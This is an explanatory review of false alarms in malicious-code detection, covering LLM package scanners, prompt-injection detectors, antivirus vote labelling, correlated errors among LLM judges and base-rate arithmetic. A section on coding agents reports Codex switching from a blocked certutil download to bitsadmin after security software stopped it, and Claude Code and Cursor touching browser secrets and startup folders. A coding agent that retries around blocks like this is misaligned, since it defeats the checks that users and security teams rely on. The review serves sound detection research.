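A language model that considers the purpose of a whole file might correct the mistakes of keyword scanners. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested this on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 12 open-weight models of 4 to 120 billion parameters. All 13 are small or dated by late-2026 standards. The researchers tried five styles of prompt and up to three settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

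In the first task, each model judged the same 103 files, 10 from malicious packages and 93 from harmless ones. The models' average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and equal 1 for a perfect result, ranged from 0.40 to 0.99, with GPT-4.1 scoring highest. Most errors were false alarms. Recall fell below 50% in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and temperature, but in 51% of them precision fell below 50%, meaning that most alarms were wrong.

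The average score fell from 0.74 with a plain request to 0.23 when the prompt included worked examples. With examples, eleven of the thirteen models never exceeded 0.22, though GPT-4.1 still got everything right. Most models therefore did little better than a model that called all 103 files malicious, which would score about 0.18.

GPT-4.1 made no mistakes in eight of its ten set-ups, but 93 harmless files are too few to show that it would suit a registry. A detector with a true false-positive rate of 3% would have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them. The researchers also chose short harmless packages, with 20 to 260 lines of code, and some of these public packages may have been in the models' training data.

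The second task used 370 packages, all malicious. The models had to identify which of 47 listed techniques, such as running hidden code or sending data to an attacker, each package used. Ryan and colleagues sorted 50,892 responses by the errors they contained.

| Result | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| All techniques correct | 0.3% |
| All real techniques found, but false ones added | 2.1% |
| Some real techniques missed, no false ones added | 16.2% |
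| Some found, some missed and some false ones added | 73.9% |
| Only false techniques reported | 6.8% |
| No techniques reported | 0.7% |

Few answers were completely correct, partly because packages often contained eight or nine techniques. But more than four in five responses named at least one technique that was not among the package's labels.

Ordinary code often triggered the false labels. Models took `requests.get`, the installation file `setup.py` or a command that writes a file as a sign of an attack. One technique on the list, "payload dropper", means code that downloads something harmful. The models applied this label wrongly 10,554 times, and only 16% of its uses were correct. The researchers note that a script that downloads a safe program often gets this label, so the three-line installation script could get it too.

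They conclude that the models rely on keywords and ignore the surrounding code. This is plausible, but they inferred it from which labels the models overused. A direct test would change the function names while keeping the behaviour the same. The finding also comes entirely from malicious packages, so it shows that models misread ordinary lines inside malware but doesn't measure how often they flag harmless packages. Some of the reference labels were also wrong. For one package, they listed an attack that the package's author had commented out, while the model correctly reported a different command that would run.

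The models did worse when a technique depended on context. They missed 88% of decoy features, which are working functions that disguise a package's real purpose. A model may read the whole file without using it to work out what the program is for.

### Tracing code back from risky functions

MalTotal, a detector for code in five programming languages, gives a language model less to read. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALTOTAL*, describe three steps:

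1. MalTotal searches a project for calls to sensitive functions, which can run commands, use the network, handle files, read private data or encrypt. It has a list of 2,147 such functions built into the five languages. A language model looks for more in the outside libraries that the project uses.
2. From each sensitive call, it works backwards and collects the code that could affect the call. This includes the functions that lead to it, the conditions under which it runs and the origin of its data.
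3. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 in the main tests, reads only these extracts and decides whether they are malicious.

In the installation script, MalTotal would find the download and the command that runs the file, then trace where the file came from. The language model would probably receive the address but not the project's documentation, so MalTotal relies mainly on structure and data flow, with little context.

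The table gives its results on labelled projects. The last column isn't in the paper but follows approximately from the other figures.

| Language | Malicious / harmless projects | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 3,188 / 3,256 | 95.7% | 96.9% | 4.3% |
| JavaScript | 3,438 / 6,107 | 93.3% | 88.9% | 3.6% |
| Go | 80 / 80 | 95.9% | 87.5% | 3.8% |
| Java | 75 / 75 | 97.1% | 88.0% | 2.7% |
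| PHP | 143 / 143 | 98.5% | 90.2% | 1.4% |

MalTotal had the highest F1 score of the nine tools in every language, though some of the others could not handle every language. But its false-positive rate for Python was over 400 times the 0.01% rate that PyPI's administrators had rejected. Its false-positive rates for Go, Java and PHP are based on only two or three false alarms each.

Tracing where data comes from mainly helped MalTotal find attacks. When the researchers switched off this step in a test on 500 samples, recall fell from 93.2% to 86.5%, while precision fell only from 95.2% to 94.3%. Cutting the extracts down to the exact lines that affect a sensitive call reduced precision more, to 88.9%. The researchers suggest that the model needs the surrounding code and the programmer's comments to interpret those lines.

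In the study, a language model labelled 694 library functions as sensitive, and the researchers found 4 errors (about 1.2%) in the 347 labels they checked. This error rate covers whether a function can do something sensitive, such as use the network. It does not measure how often harmless programs are flagged as malicious. Labelling `requests.get` as sensitive would count as correct even if the program calling it were a harmless installation script. The check also excluded the roughly 27,000 functions that the model had labelled as not sensitive, so it doesn't measure how many sensitive functions the model missed.

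A scan of about 120,000 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, gives a better idea of the false alarms. MalTotal flagged 1,553 projects, and security researchers then reviewed them by hand:

- 564 were malicious.
- 502 were false alarms, mostly tools such as remote administration programs and system monitors that run shell commands.
- 487 described themselves as security research, penetration testing or malware collections.

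By the researchers' count, about a third of the alarms were false, or almost two-thirds if the self-described research projects also count as harmless.

MalTotal wrongly flagged only about 0.4% of all scanned projects, or 0.8% with the research projects included. However, the researchers chose projects with suspicious signs of popularity, such as probable fake endorsements, so the results may not hold for GitHub as a whole.

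### When harmless data looks unfamiliar

Prompt injection detectors offer evidence on how well classifiers handle unfamiliar material, though they address a different threat. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other text to make an AI agent do something its user didn't ask for. The detector checks text entering the agent, not code the agent writes.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluated fifteen such detectors. The harmless material was partly ordinary text and partly tool output (the data an agent receives after a tool call) from two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. The table shows the results for one detector, ProtectAI v2.

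| Harmless material | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.5% |
| Business emails | 1.2% |
| Project descriptions from GitHub | 9.8% |
| AgentDojo tool outputs | 30.1% |
| τ-bench tool outputs | 66.9% |

In AgentDojo, the detector flagged at least one harmless output in 69% of tasks, and any of those alarms could have stopped the agent from finishing the task. A developer who had tested the detector only on web pages and emails would have expected about one false alarm in a hundred. Another detector, PIGuard, gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated.

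Formatting caused some of the false positives, because tool outputs often contain field names and punctuation that don't occur in normal prose. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo outputs and left only the values, PIGuard still caught about as many attacks, but its false-positive rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%.

Seeing the attack text in training helped detectors less than seeing the format they were tested on. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into τ-bench outputs, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing an instruction it had seen and 55.8% of those containing one it hadn't. Horizon-Labs, a detector trained on tool outputs but not on text from these tests, flagged none of the harmless AgentDojo outputs and 0.7% of the harmless τ-bench outputs.

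Liu concludes that the format of the training data explains where detectors work, but only two of the fifteen detectors had enough published data to check this. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 also had almost no false alarms on tool outputs, although its documentation doesn't mention training on them. Still, an output filter that rarely flags ordinary source code may do much worse on build logs, configuration files or the commands an agent runs.

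### Coding agents that act like intruders

Some researchers, including Aghakhani and colleagues, recommend watching what a program does when it runs. The usual argument is that attackers can disguise their code but still have to carry out the attack. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, tested classifiers that judge programs by recordings of their actions. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these classifiers caught about 95% of malware in sandboxes, which are isolated systems for running suspicious programs. On recordings from customers' computers, they caught about 17%. Training them on such recordings raised this to 49%.

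The drop to 17% exaggerates the effect of moving to real computers. The customers' recordings included only programs that earlier antivirus checks had left undecided, and allowing for these harder cases lowers the sandbox figure from 95% to about 60%. But programs also behave differently on real computers. Much malware stops when it detects a sandbox, so the classifiers had learned to treat a very short recording as malware, a shortcut that was useless on customers' computers.

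Coding agents have since made harmless behaviour look more like an attack. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers seven days in June 2026 on customers' Windows computers, where the company's security software blocks suspicious actions by programs. Counted by the number of computers affected, 56.2% of the blocks on coding agents came from rules against stealing passwords and other credentials, and another 28.8% came from rules about running suspicious commands or programs.

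In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official website, the same harmless task as in the three-line script. It used `certutil`, a Windows certificate tool that can also download files, and Sophos blocked the command. Codex tried several variations and then switched to another Windows tool, `bitsadmin`, which Sophos also blocked. Human intruders use both tools for downloads and try another method when one fails. Sophos had regarded that persistence as a way to tell a human attacker from a simple script, but coding agents now routinely try other methods too.

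In another case, Claude Code used a browser-control add-on that decrypted data the browser had stored. Sophos thought this was almost certainly harmless, but wrote that the rule was "right to fire" because it considers some actions risky no matter who performs them. Sophos couldn't classify a case in which Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, because it didn't have the script's contents and couldn't tell what the script was for.

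Elastic, another security company, describes a similar case on a Mac. Commands started by Claude Code logged in to a temporary web address, opened a connection that outsiders could use to reach the computer, and installed a program that starts automatically. Elastic points out that the commands an agent starts can look like a serious attack even though the agent looks trustworthy.

Sophos doesn't report how many agent sessions ran without an alarm, so its figures can't give a false-positive rate. It calls the post a first look at a short period and describes the change as "not large yet". A separate Sophos review covers a year of investigations up to June 2026. Of 86 cases tagged as involving AI, 25 were harmless developer tools that had triggered behavioural rules, 34 were real attacks that used AI, and 27 only happened to contain an AI-related keyword.

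These cases show that a rule can stop working when harmless users start doing what only attackers used to do, but not that behaviour is useless as evidence. The user's request may help an AI output filter. If the user asked Codex to install Python, the download has an obvious explanation, but accessing someone's browser passwords does not. Sophos's data can't show how much the request would help.

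### Which signals survive new data

Surface signals are the least reliable kind on unfamiliar data. Some scanners misread `re.compile()` and sample passwords. Another example is a Sophos rule, more than five years old, that looks for an unusual way of formatting text in commands, which malware authors used as a mild disguise. AI agents now write similar commands, so Sophos has had to make the rule stricter about what it matches. The evidence that surface signals cause false alarms is strong because it comes from several kinds of scanner, though the rates vary widely.

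Detection based on the structure of code has kept working after at least one substantial change, a switch of programming language. Guo and colleagues built a detector, PyGuard, around 304 patterns of actions that distinguish malicious PyPI packages from harmless ones. A language model first translates each line into a general action, such as "send data to a web address", so that the exact function name matters less. PyGuard raised 2 false alarms where existing tools raised between 1,927 and 2,117, but the comparison is biased towards PyGuard because its patterns came from those tools' mistakes. The test on npm packages is better evidence, because they are written in a different language from PyPI packages and PyGuard still classified 98.07% of them correctly. These results support structural detection moderately strongly, but they come from one team, and overall accuracy doesn't show how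 many of the errors were false alarms.

The best evidence for data flow comes from MalTotal's test on 260 malicious packages from after January 2025, which its language model could not have seen in training. MalTotal still caught 92.6% of the Python packages and 92.5% of the JavaScript ones, compared with 96.9% and 88.9% in the older collection. But MalTotal also uses structure, and the test can't separate its effect from that of data flow. The new packages were all malicious, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on new harmless code.

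Checking context has reduced alarms more than any other method, but the evidence that the reduction was correct is also the weakest. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that scanners on one skill marketplace, ClawHub, flagged 46.8% of its skills. The researchers took 2,887 flagged cases from several sources and checked whether each skill fitted the GitHub project it came from. Only 15, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The researchers had no reliable labels to compare with, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,872 were harmless.

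Some skills may not have been harmless. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills on three marketplaces that already scan what they publish, including ClawHub. An attacker can also take over a project whose context looks trustworthy. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub projects that a stranger could have claimed, affecting 121 skills, including one with more than 1,000 installs.

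## How far antivirus engines agree, and why

Anyone who trains or tests a detector needs ground truth, the labels that count as correct. Analysing one sample by hand can take hours, and millions of new malware samples appear each month (Joyce, Raff and Nicholas, 2022, *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*). Most researchers therefore submit their files to VirusTotal and count how many engines flag each one.

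*Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 research papers from 2008 to 2018 that used VirusTotal. Of these, 93 explained how they turned the engines' verdicts into labels, and 82 of those used a threshold, a minimum number or share of engines that had to flag a file.

| Engines that had to flag a file | Papers |
|---|---|
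| One | 50 |
| Two to four | 9 |
| Five or more | 15 |
| A fixed share of all engines | 8 |

Ten papers counted only reputable engines, but they chose different ones and gave no clear criterion. Of the 115 papers, 104 used a single scan, although engines' verdicts change over time.

Researchers still label files this way. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) requires alarms from four of 71 engines, a threshold it describes as conservative. *MH-1M* (2025), a dataset of 1.34 million Android apps, also relies on VirusTotal. Its creators found in earlier work that a higher threshold makes malware labels more trustworthy but misses much more of the malware.

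### Agreement, correctness and independence

Counting votes makes sense if several engines are unlikely to make the same mistake. Whether they are depends on three properties that are easy to confuse. Two engines agree on a file if they give the same verdict. A verdict is correct if it matches what the file really is. Two engines make independent errors if a mistake by one doesn't change the chance that the other is mistaken.

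Suppose two engines scan 10,000 harmless files and each wrongly flags 100 of them. If their errors are independent, they will flag about one file in common and agree on about 98% of all the files. If the second engine copies the first, they will flag the same 100 files and agree on every file. Copying therefore raises the agreement rate by only about two percentage points, but it increases the number of harmless files flagged by both engines about 100-fold.

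The engines in both pairs are 99% correct, so high accuracy doesn't show that errors are independent. Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two engines that decided by coin toss would be independent and wrong half the time. Nor does agreement show accuracy, because two copies of a bad engine agree on every file. The only certain link is that engines that never made a mistake would always agree.

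### A year of daily scans

Zhu and colleagues tested how stable the verdicts are by having 65 engines rescan 14,423 Windows programs every day for over a year. Users had first submitted the programs to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018. At least one engine flagged about half of them that day, and no engine flagged the rest.

The engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. About 68% of these changes were part of brief reversals, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Two-thirds of all changes followed an update to the engine. Another 15% happened with no change to the engine's version or update date, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

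Of the files that no engine flagged on the first day, only 19% went the whole year without an alarm. Some of the later alarms were probably overdue detections and others were mistakes, but the main dataset has no ground truth to tell them apart.

Voting removed most of this instability. The table shows how many files would have received different labels on different days.

| Engines needed to label a file malicious | Files whose label changed during the year |
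|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| Any number from 2 to 31 | Under 10% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

With a threshold of two, a label usually stays the same when one engine changes its verdict, because the other engines' verdicts keep the total on the same side of the threshold. The most popular choice in the survey, a threshold of one, is therefore one of the least stable. This is a strong argument for voting, although a label that stays the same all year can still be wrong.

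The sample was small for a service that received over a million files a day. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) have since studied the subject again with far more files in *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples*.

### Engines that move together

Zhu and colleagues also looked for engines whose verdicts changed in the same way at about the same time. They found five groups containing 16 of the 65 engines. The largest group had six: Ad-Aware, BitDefender, Emsisoft, ESET-NOD32, GData and MicroWorld-eScan. On average, a pair of engines from this group gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts for 98% of the files. Another group contained Microsoft, Cyren and two McAfee engines. The remaining groups were pairs with a known business connection, such as AVG and Avast, which had merged.

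Easy files explain part of the 98%, since many engines will pass an obviously harmless program day after day. But the other 49 engines scanned the same files and didn't form groups this similar.

Such groups may form because engines copy each other. Some engines, including F-Secure and Comodo, often changed a verdict within a week of other engines doing the same. Zhu and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove copying, because engines may react at different speeds to the same outside source, such as a shared blocklist.

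Joyce and colleagues examined 25 million VirusTotal reports from 2006 to 2016 and tested how much of the agreement between engines could come from direct links, such as copying or licensed technology. Direct links explained less than researchers had assumed. Relationships between engines also changed considerably over time, and overall agreement rose and fell even in months when VirusTotal's set of engines stayed the same.

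Security companies also depend on common sources of information. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent harmless but suspicious-looking programs to 30 security vendors and tracked where the information went. While 67% of the vendors ran the programs, only 17% shared what they found, and four vendors redistributed much of the information. The vendors mostly shared web addresses rather than the programs themselves, so the study shows that they depend on common sources, but not that they copy file verdicts.

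### The arithmetic of dependent votes

Suppose five engines each wrongly flag 2% of harmless files, and a researcher labels a file malicious if at least three engines flag it. If the errors are independent, the chance of exactly three false alarms on a harmless file is 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98², because there are ten ways to choose three engines out of five. Adding the much smaller chances of four and five false alarms gives 0.0078%, or about 1 harmless file in 13,000.

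If all five engines take their verdicts from one source, they make the same mistakes. Every false alarm then gets five votes, and the vote mislabels 2% of harmless files.

| Relationship between the five engines | Harmless files with three or more alarms |
|---|---|
| All independent | 1 in 13,000 |
| Two share a source, three are independent | 1 in 845 |
| Three or more share a source | 1 in 50 |

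Three engines with a common source are enough to reach the threshold, so the two independent engines offer no protection against an error those three share. A threshold guards against a shared error only if it is larger than the number of engines that share the error. The rule of four engines out of 71 would have failed this test with the engines of 2018 and 2019, because the largest group with a common source had six members.

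Engines can also make the same mistakes without any contact. Suppose that 10% of harmless files are packed, and that each of the five engines flags 20% of the packed files and none of the others. Each engine still has an overall false-positive rate of 2%. Even if the engines judge packed files independently of one another, about 5.8% of those files will get flags from at least three engines, which is 1 in 173 of all harmless files. That is 75 times the rate for fully independent errors. A shared weakness like this could explain some of the agreement that Joyce and colleagues couldn't trace to direct links.

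### Plain and obfuscated programs

To test whether the votes were correct, Zhu and colleagues needed files they knew to be malicious or harmless without relying on an antivirus engine. They made 120 malicious files by obfuscating four known ransomware programs with two commercial tools, and checked that each file still did damage. They used the same tools to make 80 obfuscated harmless files from a sorting program and a text editor. They also used 156 unobfuscated harmless programs built from public source code.

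The engines raised almost no false alarms on the plain programs. On the obfuscated ones, about 75% of the engines raised at least one false alarm, and about 25% of all engines flagged more than 70% of the files. Some of the engines that raised none detected little or none of the obfuscated malware.

The researchers identified nine engines that earlier papers had singled out as trustworthy. In their results, they name five of the nine (AVG, McAfee, Microsoft, Sophos and Symantec) among the engines that flagged most of the obfuscated files, harmless or not, although in their discussion they count four. Kaspersky, also one of the nine, caught most of the malware with relatively few false alarms, as did the less well-known Jiangmin and Zillya.

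The best threshold therefore depended on the files. For plain goodware, any threshold from 2 to 15 engines worked well. For obfuscated goodware, the researchers could catch half of the ransomware with a precision above 95% only with a threshold of about 45 to 55 of the 65 engines. No more than about 3 of the 80 harmless files would then be labeled malware, but the other half of the ransomware would pass as harmless. Counting only the nine reputable engines was hardly better, because a precision above 90% again meant missing about half of the ransomware.

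These percentages could be quite different for other software. The 80 harmless files came from only two programs, so an engine that wrongly flagged one program probably wrongly flagged many of its variants. The contrast with the plain files is more reliable, and matches the earlier experiments on packed goodware.

Zhu and colleagues also ran 36 vendors' desktop products on the same files, and 26 of them had higher average precision than the same vendor's engine on VirusTotal. Researchers who label files through VirusTotal therefore often get more false alarms than they would from the desktop products.

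### Kaspersky's harmless test files

In early 2010 the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky publicly tested whether other vendors would repeat its mistakes. Its account on Securelist, *On the way to better testing*, begins with an earlier experiment by a German computer magazine, which created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to flag it and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged the file.

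Kaspersky then created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten of them and repeatedly uploaded all 20. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten files. The error could easily have spread through VirusTotal, which forwards files to vendors whose engines have missed them.

Kaspersky acknowledged that overly sensitive rules, not copying, probably caused some of the alarms. Its account gives no results for the ten files without a false detection, which could have shown how many alarms had this cause. ESET, a competitor, objected in WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least one had called them merely "suspicious". But ESET agreed that a false alarm could spread through the industry if vendors added detections without checking the file. The two companies'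 later joint statement, Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, treats such spreading as a major problem.

Another Russian company, Dr.Web, described a similar test to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory they were clean. Seven products flagged them at once, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web had never flagged the files, so the spread apparently began with other products' own mistakes. The account comes from Dr.Web's chief executive and covers only two files.

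KrebsOnSecurity was following up a Reuters story in which anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky of later sabotaging rivals by tricking their products into flagging good files. Kaspersky denied it. The accusation doesn't affect the 2010 test. Kaspersky Lab (2015) pointed out that it had published that test along with the sample files.

Vendors had reasons to follow one another's verdicts. According to the Reuters story carried by Lincoln Daily News, sharing samples and verdicts helped companies identify new viruses faster. Kaspersky also blamed product tests. Testers with hundreds of thousands of files couldn't check each one, so they counted a file as malware if enough scanners flagged it. A product lost points when it correctly passed a harmless file that enough others had flagged.

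Harley and Canto describe the same pressure with packers in *Man, Myth, Malware and Multi-Scanning* (2011). An antivirus product that passes a packer because legitimate software also uses it looks worse than one that flags the packer. Harley worked with ESET and Canto for the company behind VirusTotal, and they advise against using VirusTotal to rank products or to establish what a file is.

### How a false alarm becomes a training label

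A false alarm on packed goodware can become part of the data that teaches the next detector:

1. A developer packs a harmless program, and several engines flag it because of the packer.
2. VirusTotal sends the file to vendors that missed it, and some of them add a detection without analysing it.
3. The number of alarms passes a researcher's threshold, so the program enters a training set as malware.
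4. A classifier trained on that set learns to associate packing with malware.
5. A vendor builds the classifier into its engine, which then flags the next harmless program with that packer.

Good evidence supports most of these steps separately. Tests on packed and obfuscated goodware support the first, the Kaspersky test the second, and the survey of 93 papers the third. Experiments by Balzarotti and Vigna support the fourth, though they used correctly labelled files. None of these studies followed a file through all five steps, so they don't show how often the whole loop occurs.

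In a dataset of 2,000 malicious and 2,000 harmless programs, with half of each group packed, packing doesn't help a classifier distinguish the two. But suppose the engines' votes label 30% of the packed harmless programs as malware and get everything else right. The "malware" group grows to 2,300 files, of which 1,300 (57%) are packed. The "harmless" group shrinks to 1,700, of which 700 (41%) are packed. Packing is now associated with the malware label solely because of the engines' errors, and a classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat it as suspicious.

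Testing the classifier on files with the same kind of labels would hide the problem. The test would count flagging the 300 mislabelled programs as 300 correct detections, and a better classifier that recognised them as harmless would appear to have missed malware. ESET's *AV Testing Exposed* says that collections of "malicious" files always include some harmless or broken ones, and that to remove them, a tester would need to sort files more accurately than all the tested products.

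Some researchers, including Aghakhani and colleagues, discard files on which their sources disagree. This removes many wrong labels, but it also removes many of the hardest files, and it can't catch an error that all the sources share.

### Weighting the votes

Researchers can partly correct for this problem if they know which engines tend to give the same verdicts. Zhu and colleagues suggest treating such engines as redundant votes and giving them less weight. In the example with five engines, suppose three share a source. If those three count as one vote, there are three votes in all, and a researcher might require two to label a file as malware. The share of harmless files labeled as malware then falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 845.

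The weights need to be updated regularly. Joyce and colleagues recommend letting them vary with time, because relationships between engines are unstable. The weights may also have to vary with the type of file. When Zhu and colleagues repeated part of their study on 2,071 Android apps, ESET-NOD32 was no longer in the largest group. F-Secure and Comodo, which had tended to follow other engines on Windows files, tended to lead on the Android apps.

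Grouping engines doesn't help much when they share a weakness without forming a distinct group, as in the example where all five treat packed files as suspicious. For obfuscated files, Zhu and colleagues suggest counting only engines that have done well on such files. To identify those engines, someone still has to label some obfuscated files reliably by other means.

### When language models check each other

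Developers of AI filters also use one model to label data for another, or to review another's alarms. Whether this produces the same shared errors depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. Several studies have measured this similarity, but none asked models to identify malicious code.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In another collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their developers and designs differed.

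Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, which correctly answered questions that the graders got wrong. Alfano and colleagues' filter could likewise be marked correct for repeating mistakes made by the language model that labelled its data.

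Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

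n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Methods that give better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. Weighting may therefore help less with language models than with antivirus engines that fall into a few obvious groups.

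Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But that kind of difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap on this task. A medical study, *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), likewise found that many high-risk errors were unanimous in panels of three models.

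Choosing models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this on 15 models that judged whether statements were true, using both the models' written answers and probes, which read a model's activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

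Their formula shows why. If two judges make an error at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Some of the overlap in the judges' errors would occur by chance, and the rest comes from correlation. The judges in the study made many errors, so chance accounted for about half of the overlap, and reducing the correlation had little effect on that half.

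The balance is different when errors are rare. Suppose a filter and a second model each wrongly flag 2% of harmless requests, and the service blocks a request only if both flag it.

| Correlation between errors | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 2,500 |
| 0.26 | 1 in 182 |
| 0.36 | 1 in 134 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 1 in 50 |

Nearly all of the overlap here comes from correlation, so lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would prevent about a quarter of the wrongful blocks. A second model helps at any correlation below 1, but at these values it prevents far fewer mistakes than it would if the two models' errors were independent. The correlations in the table come from judgements about true and false statements, and the correlation for security requests could be higher or lower.

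Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without ground truth. They give two models a statement and its opposite, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, each must be wrong about one of them. The check misses cases where the models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Training a judge to be more consistent therefore makes its remaining errors harder to find this way.

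## What the rarity of malicious code does to the meaning of an alarm

Even a filter trained on perfect labels will raise mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare enough. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability after new evidence, shows how rare they must be for this to happen.

### From error rates to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen request is harmful and sets off an alarm is b × r. The chance that it is harmless and sets off an alarm is (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first chance divided by the sum of the two:

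precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 request in 10,000 is harmful and that a filter has a recall of 99%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the filter catches 99 of them. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9,999 | About 1 in 100 |
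| 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.05% | 99 | 500 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.01% | 99 | 100 | About half |

If harmful requests are rare, recall is high, and the false-positive rate equals the base rate, about half the alarms are correct. Montaruli and colleagues' PyPI malware detector came close to this in practice. Its false-positive rate and the share of new packages it correctly flagged as malicious were both about 0.1%, and 53% of its alarms were correct.

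Better recall helps much less. Even if a filter with a 1% false-positive rate caught every harmful request, about 99 of 100 alarms would still be false.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

The first row of the table uses numbers from a medical example in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). A disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy ones. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick. People usually guess a much higher number because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

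Axelsson applied this to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small office network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 is part of an intrusion. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At the same false-positive rate but a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% of its alarms would still be correct. The false-positive rate therefore limits such a system far more than its recall does.

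He also thought, based on studies of operators in power stations and factories, that most operators would stop trusting a device if half of its alarms were false. He knew of no such experiments in computer security.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of permission prompts in Claude Code, a coding agent that can require the user's approval before it runs each command. Permission prompts are similar to alarms because both call for attention to something that is nearly always harmless. In the study, 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command in one of the prompts. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

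A filter that blocks requests automatically isn't subject to this kind of fatigue. Its false alarms mainly harm the users it blocks, whether or not anyone at the company reviews the alarms.

### Counting requests or sessions

A small error rate per check can add up over a long coding session. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless checks and a session has 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

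The checks in a session often cover the same files and earlier messages, so whatever triggered one alarm is likely to trigger another. The same total number of false alarms therefore falls on a smaller share of sessions than it would if the checks were independent.

Suppose that 1% of projects contain something that gives each check a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that the other 99% never cause one. The average is still 0.1% per check. Over 50 checks, almost every session on the first group of projects has at least one false alarm, so the filter stops about 1% of all sessions instead of 4.9%. But programmers working on those projects would be stopped in nearly every session, despite a published error rate of 0.1%.

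An attack with many steps also gives a filter more chances to catch it. If a filter has a 20% chance of catching each of ten harmful steps, and the checks are independent, it will catch at least one step 89% of the time. OpenAI argues that the most serious cyber risks are best judged by whole operations rather than single actions. A developer who judges whole operations can accept lower recall on each step, and so can set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm.

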